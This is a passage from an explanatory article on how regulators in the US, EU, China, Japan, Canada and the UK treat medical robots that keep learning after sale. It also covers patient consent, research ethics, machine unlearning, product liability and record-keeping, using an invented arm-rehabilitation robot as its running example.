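The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might regularly repeat standard tests, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for falling performance. This could work for a conversational robot if a nurse can correct its mistakes. It is much less suitable for a robot that moves patients, because monitoring detects an injury only after it has happened. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

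None of this is policy. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### How the EU treats a system that goes on learning

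In the European Union, the arm robot would have to satisfy both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. Independent organisations called *notified bodies* assess most devices that carry more than minimal risk. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a device that needs such an assessment, or a safety component of one.

The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), clarifies that AI meant only to optimise performance or add convenience has no safety function. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. The arm robot's policy would very probably count as one, because it controls the force on a weak arm.

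Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 43 says that changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documents for the first assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes.

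Nightly learning is therefore possible in principle, but Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. It is unclear, for example, whether a manufacturer could write only "the network will keep improving" or would have to give limits, such as "the setting k will stay between 0 and 4". Until official standards specify this, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documents. On that reading, a version that detected 94% of spasms instead of 90% could need a new assessment if the advance description hadn't covered the improvement.

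The AI Act and device law are also poorly aligned. Khan and Saeed note that device law has no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification". Notified bodies oversee changes to devices mainly through the maker's quality system. An update could fall within the maker's AI Act plan and still raise questions under device law.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The arm robot that gave low targets to everybody with a weak grip, then learned from their poor recovery, would be a clear case of such a feedback loop. The article does not prescribe a method, so the maker would have to justify its own remedy, such as a comparison group. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies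 legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness.

### When do the EU rules start?

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices don't apply until 2 August 2028. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

If the maker sells its first unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It isn't clear whether retraining the network would count as a design change. If it does, the exemption for a robot that retrains every night could last one day instead of years.

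A reform of EU device law is also pending. Bristows, a law firm, reports that the European Commission's proposal would let a notified body and a manufacturer agree on a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer could then make the planned changes without new approval, much as in the United States. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee kept most of the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the full Parliament would vote in December.

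The Commission had also wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, reports that Parliament and the member states decided against this in May 2026. But they gave the Commission the power to limit particular AI Act duties where device law protects patients equally well, and it must specify those cases by August 2027. Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the remaining overlap to be settled mainly through the device-law reform.

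### China, Japan, Canada and the UK

China's regulator requires a model to stay locked in clinical use. The arm robot could collect data for its maker to retrain the network elsewhere, but the maker would have to validate the new version before clinics used it. Under a 2022 guideline, retraining on more data counts as a major change, which needs approval, if there is a statistically significant difference in performance between the new version and the registered one. As noted earlier, a test like this favours makers that use few test patients.

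Japan has had a legal route for planned changes since 2020. The regulator reviews the maker's plan, and the maker then notifies the regulator before each change, so the route suits occasional updates better than nightly ones.

In 2023, the Canadian and UK regulators joined the FDA in publishing principles for predetermined change control plans. Khan and Saeed summarise the principles as saying that planned changes should be clearly defined, verifiable, based on risk and consistent with the device's original purpose. Canada accepts such plans in licence applications under guidance from 2025. Unlike section 515C in the United States, the principles don't themselves exempt a UK maker from any approval.

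### Robots that are not medical devices

Whether a robot is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The US definition covers products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or function. It excludes a cart that delivers linen and a companion robot sold only for conversation. Some products are borderline, such as an arm trainer for general fitness. Mondaq reports that the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software, and that experts at an FDA advisory meeting wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products.

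A robot that keeps learning could cross that line after sale. For example, a companion robot might learn from its owner's reactions to give advice about pain or medicines. Its maker's stated purpose would not have changed, and because no device regulator had reviewed the robot, it would have no authorised change plan to limit what it learned.

Khan and Saeed discuss a similar problem with software that advises clinicians. If regulation depends only on the maker's stated purpose, a maker can avoid it by calling its product "advisory". They would have regulators also consider how the software can foreseeably influence decisions about an individual patient. That approach would suit companion robots too, but somebody would have to check what the robots were doing months after sale.

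EU law covers some of this gap. Its general product safety rules require makers to consider a product's learning functions where relevant. The AI Act also bans AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion robot that manipulated somebody with dementia, but probably not one that only flattered them.

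Delivery robots fall under EU machinery law. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 takes machinery out of most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add similar AI requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Under the new definition, software that stops a delivery robot from hitting a patient has a safety function, but software that only finds the quickest route does not. Route-finding software could still count as a safety component if its failure put people in danger.

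### Are the rules too strict or too loose?

Some critics want fewer checks on AI devices. Paragon Health Institute (2025) would limit AI-specific monitoring to devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm, and leave the rest to ordinary device rules. Ordinary rules seem reasonable for a locked program that measures bones on X-rays. The arm robot would still need AI-specific monitoring because its network changes every night and it can injure a patient's shoulder.

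Delaying improvements to devices can also harm patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that regulation without well-designed change plans could slow improvements to surgical systems that learn from use. *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), from the device industry association MedTech Europe, supports the EU reform and argues that relying on shared international audits would cut costs and speed up access without reducing safety.

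TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, by contrast, warns that the member states' position on the reform would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. TÜV-Verband represents German testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in these checks, while MedTech Europe's members have an interest in avoiding the cost. The warning still matters for learning robots, because a maker that writes, runs and marks its own nightly test may not notice what the test leaves out.

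US change plans have this weakness even when the maker follows them perfectly. The FDA reviews the plan once, and said in its 2024 guidance that it doesn't intend to re-review the adequacy of changes made under the plan, even when the maker submits its next application. If the arm robot's test included too few spasms, all 250 versions released in a year could pass with the same fault. The regular expert reviews that Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend for long-running systems would give someone outside the company a chance to find the fault.

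## What are patients owed, and who answers for a robot that has changed?

Patients should know that a learning robot will change, which limits will stay fixed, and whether their sessions will train it for use with other people. If the robot learns something dangerous in a clinic and injures somebody, new European Union rules will usually make its maker liable, provided the maker could still update it. Authorising a robot for sale doesn't settle what patients should be told or who is liable for injuries.

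### Two robots that were once identical

Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, point out that a learning system changes over time (*diachronic evolution*) and that its copies at different sites come to differ from one another (*synchronic variation*).

In an invented example, two clinics, Hill and River, buy identical arm robots, and each robot retrains only on its own clinic's patients. Hill treats ten people a year who have muscle spasms, and River treats 100. At first, both robots detect 90 of every 100 spasms. A year later, River's robot detects 96 and Hill's only 80, because Hill's robot has had few spasms to train on and has begun to lose its ability to detect them.

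Both kinds of variation weaken consent. A patient who agreed to treatment at Hill in January and returns in December is treated by a robot that misses twice as many spasms. A patient who moves from River to Hill is treated by one that misses five times as many, although it has the same name and leaflet. Hatherley and Sparrow conclude that standard information may not be enough for informed consent, and that makers may be unable to describe the risks of a particular copy. They apply this to machines that deliver treatment, since doctors don't normally have to tell patients which software informed their advice.

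Change over time needn't be unfair if the robot improves for everybody. Differences between copies are harder to defend. People with spasms get worse care at Hill only because few others like them go there. Pooling the two clinics' data would keep the robots identical but could harm people with tremor. If Hill treats most of the region's people with tremor, its robot may have learned to tell a tremor from a spasm, and a network trained mainly on other clinics' patients may lose that skill.

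A therapist who works at both clinics has to remember that Hill's robot needs closer watching, though that may no longer be true next month. Hatherley and Sparrow accept that staff already cope with equipment that differs between hospitals, but worry that these systems could change faster than people can adjust. They also expect some clinicians to try to steer what the robots learn by choosing which data to enter. If a therapist left failed sessions out of the records, for example, the robot would learn from data that made its work look better than it was.

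More copies also mean more chances of a disaster. If each of 100 separately learning robots has a 1% chance of going badly wrong in a year, the chance that at least one goes badly wrong is 63%.

### Is it treatment or research?

In 2024 the same two philosophers and two colleagues argued that this kind of learning usually counts as medical research. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Treatment aims to help the patient being treated, while research aims at general knowledge that can help others.
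2. Developers who train a medical model on patients' data before launch are doing research.
3. Learning after launch continues the same process for the same purpose, and the patient would usually get the same benefit from a system that didn't learn from them.
4. Learning after launch is therefore research too.
5. Research can set the researchers' interests against the patient's, so patients are owed review by an ethics committee and, in most cases, a request for consent.

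The arm robot's numbers support the third premise. A patient who attends 24 sessions over eight weeks supplies 0.03% of the 80,000 sessions held at 100 clinics in that time, so a shared network can hardly improve her own treatment by learning from her. The fifth premise is also plausible. A patient with an unusual kind of spasm provides valuable training data, so the maker has a reason to encourage her to use the robot even if a therapist would serve her better.

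The argument does not apply to learning that serves only the patient it comes from. Adjusting that patient's assistance setting k is ordinary care, unless the maker also uses the results to improve other people's robots.

One reply compares the machine to a junior doctor. Mitchell (2024), in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, summarises an argument by Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a US teaching hospital. Weiss would treat such a system as "another form of learning healthcare provider" and supervise it as senior doctors supervise trainees. Trainees practise on patients partly to learn how to treat future ones, and no ethics committee reviews each trainee, so helping future patients isn't enough by itself to turn care into research.

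The comparison works less well for supervision. A senior doctor can ask a trainee to explain a decision, but nobody can question a network with a million weights. A trainee's bad habit also stays with that trainee, whereas one learned by a shared network could spread to 100 clinics by the next morning.

Another reply is to reject the sharp line between research and care. In 2013, Ruth Faden and colleagues proposed that oversight of a learning activity should depend on its risks and burdens, not on whether it is labelled research or care. They also thought patients had some duty to contribute to this learning, since they benefit from what medicine learned from earlier patients. But that duty is hard to impose on Hill's patients with tremor if the update they help to train makes their own care worse.

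An ethics committee could review the arm robot's learning programme once, including its limits and tests, instead of reviewing every nightly version. The 2024 argument is also compatible with a compromise in which a few devices learn under research rules and other clinics later receive frozen, tested versions. Only patients at the learning sites would then need to decide whether to take part.

### What can a patient agree to?

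A clinic can't tell patients in advance what a robot will learn, but it can tell them how often the robot changes, who or what checks each version, how well the current one performs, and which limits learning can't change, such as a maximum force of 30 newtons. It can also explain how to stop the robot and what will happen to the recordings. The patient then agrees to a treatment that can change within set limits, rather than a fixed one.

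*Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* (2021) accepts consent to self-learning AI only if the doctor keeps direct control of the final decision. That condition suits software that advises a doctor, but a therapist can't approve each of the arm robot's pushes. The clinic should tell the patient that they are relying on fixed limits and a stop button instead.

Clinics should ask patients for consent again when treatment would go beyond what they agreed to. Examples are a higher force limit, a new type of exercise, a newly discovered risk, or a move to a clinic whose copy of the robot behaves differently. Asking before every session would mean 24 forms in one course of treatment, and people would soon sign without reading. For an ordinary update within the agreed limits, a notice is probably enough.

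A patient should also be able to refuse to let a robot learn from her. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that research and care have to stay separate even when more data would improve a learning system. Refusal is easy to arrange for the arm robot, because the patient can use the same version as everybody else while the clinic keeps her sessions out of training. Her care should stay the same if she refuses, because otherwise she isn't free to choose. But she can't stop the robot from adjusting her own setting without changing her treatment, and the clinic still needs a safety log of what the robot did to her.

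Refusals can affect other patients. If five of Hill's ten patients with spasms refuse, its robot loses half of its data on spasms, while five refusals at River would remove 5%. This justifies explaining to patients why the data matter, but not pressuring them.

For people with dementia, a signed consent form at the start is not enough. Kubota and colleagues note that someone who can no longer carry out a decision can often still express a wish. They also report that more older adults are adopting assistive technology to prepare for possible memory problems. That would be a good time to ask them what they would allow a robot to learn later. Once a person can't weigh the choice, someone with legal authority has to make it. If the person then pushes the robot away, staff should stop the session, even if the consent form allows it.

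Kubota and colleagues warn that people with dementia may mistake a robot for a human, and may cooperate more readily with one that looks or sounds like a trusted carer. So a person, not the robot, should ask for consent to the robot's learning.

### Deleting a patient from the robot

Suppose four patients needed 10, 12, 14 and 24 newtons of force from the arm robot, and it starts each new patient at the average, 15 newtons. The fourth patient asks the clinic to delete her data. The clinic erases her file, but the robot still starts new patients at 15 newtons instead of the 12 it would use without her data.

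Removing a patient's data from an average is easy. If four patients' values average 15 and hers is 24, the other three average (15 × 4 − 24)/3 = 12. Removing her influence from a neural network is much harder, because each update started from the weights left by earlier updates, so her sessions affected every later change. Copies of her data may also remain in backups and in the old recordings that the maker replays during training to prevent the network from forgetting.

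*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove such an influence. The surest method is to go back to a version from before her first session and retrain without her data. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the retraining needed by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one patient's data means redoing at most about a twentieth of the training. But each model learns from less data. If only ten patients had spasms, at least ten of the 20 models would have no spasms in their training data.

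Faster methods adjust a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data, but the data's influence can return. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models after unlearning that was meant to preserve their other abilities. The models retained 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing their weights less precisely. Developers often compress models this way to fit them on small computers, including those in robots.

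Inspecting a model's weights can't prove that a patient's data was deleted from it. Anvith Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that training with and without a particular record can produce the same weights, so an inspector needs evidence of how the developers trained the model. As of 2026, a maker can prove deletion by documenting a full retraining without the patient's data. If the maker uses a faster method, tests can show only that certain attempts to find the patient's influence failed.

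Deleting a patient's data can endanger other people if it removes one of the few examples of a spasm, so the maker should test the resulting version like any other update. Storing what the robot learns about each patient separately avoids much of this problem, because the clinic can then delete a patient's setting k without changing the network.

Privacy law deals with this only indirectly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent and the clinic has no other legal ground for using the data. One exception applies when erasure would seriously impair research. Classing the robot's learning as research could therefore give a patient a stronger claim to be asked for consent but a weaker claim to have her data deleted.

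Whether the right to deletion covers a model's weights depends on whether they still count as personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, said that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. If developers trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order them to delete it. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, gives patients no general right to have their data deleted. But in 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected illegally from children.

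### Who is liable for what it learned?

Suppose Hill's robot injures a patient by pushing through a spasm that it would have detected on the day it arrived. The maker might blame the clinic's unusual mix of patients, the clinic might blame the maker's learning method, and the therapist might say that nobody mentioned the robot had changed. Fosch-Villaronga argues in *Regulating Healthcare Robot and AI Technologies* that a robot's complexity is no reason to remove human responsibility.

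The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that go on sale or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older robots stay under the 1985 directive. An injured patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

Makers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after sale. The new directive removes this defence for software within the maker's control, and a maker has control if it can supply updates. The maker of Hill's robot would therefore probably be liable for what the robot learned, and could also be liable for failing to send a necessary safety update. According to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), makers may be liable if a product that keeps learning develops unexpected harmful behaviour. A maker can still argue that nobody could have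 discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. That argument looks weak here because researchers have published so much about catastrophic forgetting.

It is less clear when learning makes a product defective. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) observes that the directive addresses this question only in a limited way. Courts must consider a product's ability to learn, but the basic test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Hill's patients might reasonably expect the original 90% detection rate, or River's 96%. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, but a court would have to decide whether another copy of the same robot counts as a better product.

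A hospital counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. Goodwin's *EU Updates Its Product Liability Regime* (2025) notes that continuous learning can itself be a substantial modification. If the maker designed and authorised the learning, Hill shouldn't become the manufacturer just by using the robot. It might become one if its engineers retrained the network with their own tools or removed the force limit. Legal scholar Marija Ampovska calls the question of when a hospital or clinician becomes a manufacturer underexplored.

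Hospitals and therapists can also face negligence claims under national law, which the directive leaves in place. A claim against a therapist who ignored a patient's complaint of pain would be much stronger than one against a therapist who had no way to know that the robot had changed. A mistake by the hospital doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, and the maker can't use a consent form to exclude its liability.

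US courts have traditionally judged a product by its condition when the maker sold it, though many states also require makers to warn of dangers found later. It is unclear how these rules apply to a robot that changes every night. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked many state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review, so a patient's chance of winning a claim may depend on whether the robot went through that review.

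### Logs as evidence

An injured patient can't see what the robot had learned, but under the EU directive, a court can require the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds if she presents a plausible claim. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. A maker that never kept a log has none to disclose, but it may still be liable. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the maker proves otherwise.

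A good log can also clear someone of blame. It might show that the therapist pressed stop immediately, that the clinic had loosened a limit, or that the network had output a command for 45 newtons of force. To find out why the network produced that command, investigators would need to rerun the version in use that day. Patients generally have ten years from the robot's entry into service to start a claim, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A maker that releases 250 versions a year would have to keep 2,500 versions to cover ten years.

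If a robot is substantially modified, the period restarts when the modified robot goes on sale or enters service. DataGuidance, a legal information service, says the same principles apply to software changes. A large enough update could therefore extend the time during which the maker can be held liable.

Keeping logs for that long conflicts with deleting patients' data. But the GDPR allows a clinic to keep data it needs for legal claims, so the clinic could remove a patient's sessions from future training and still keep a restricted-access record of what the robot did to her.
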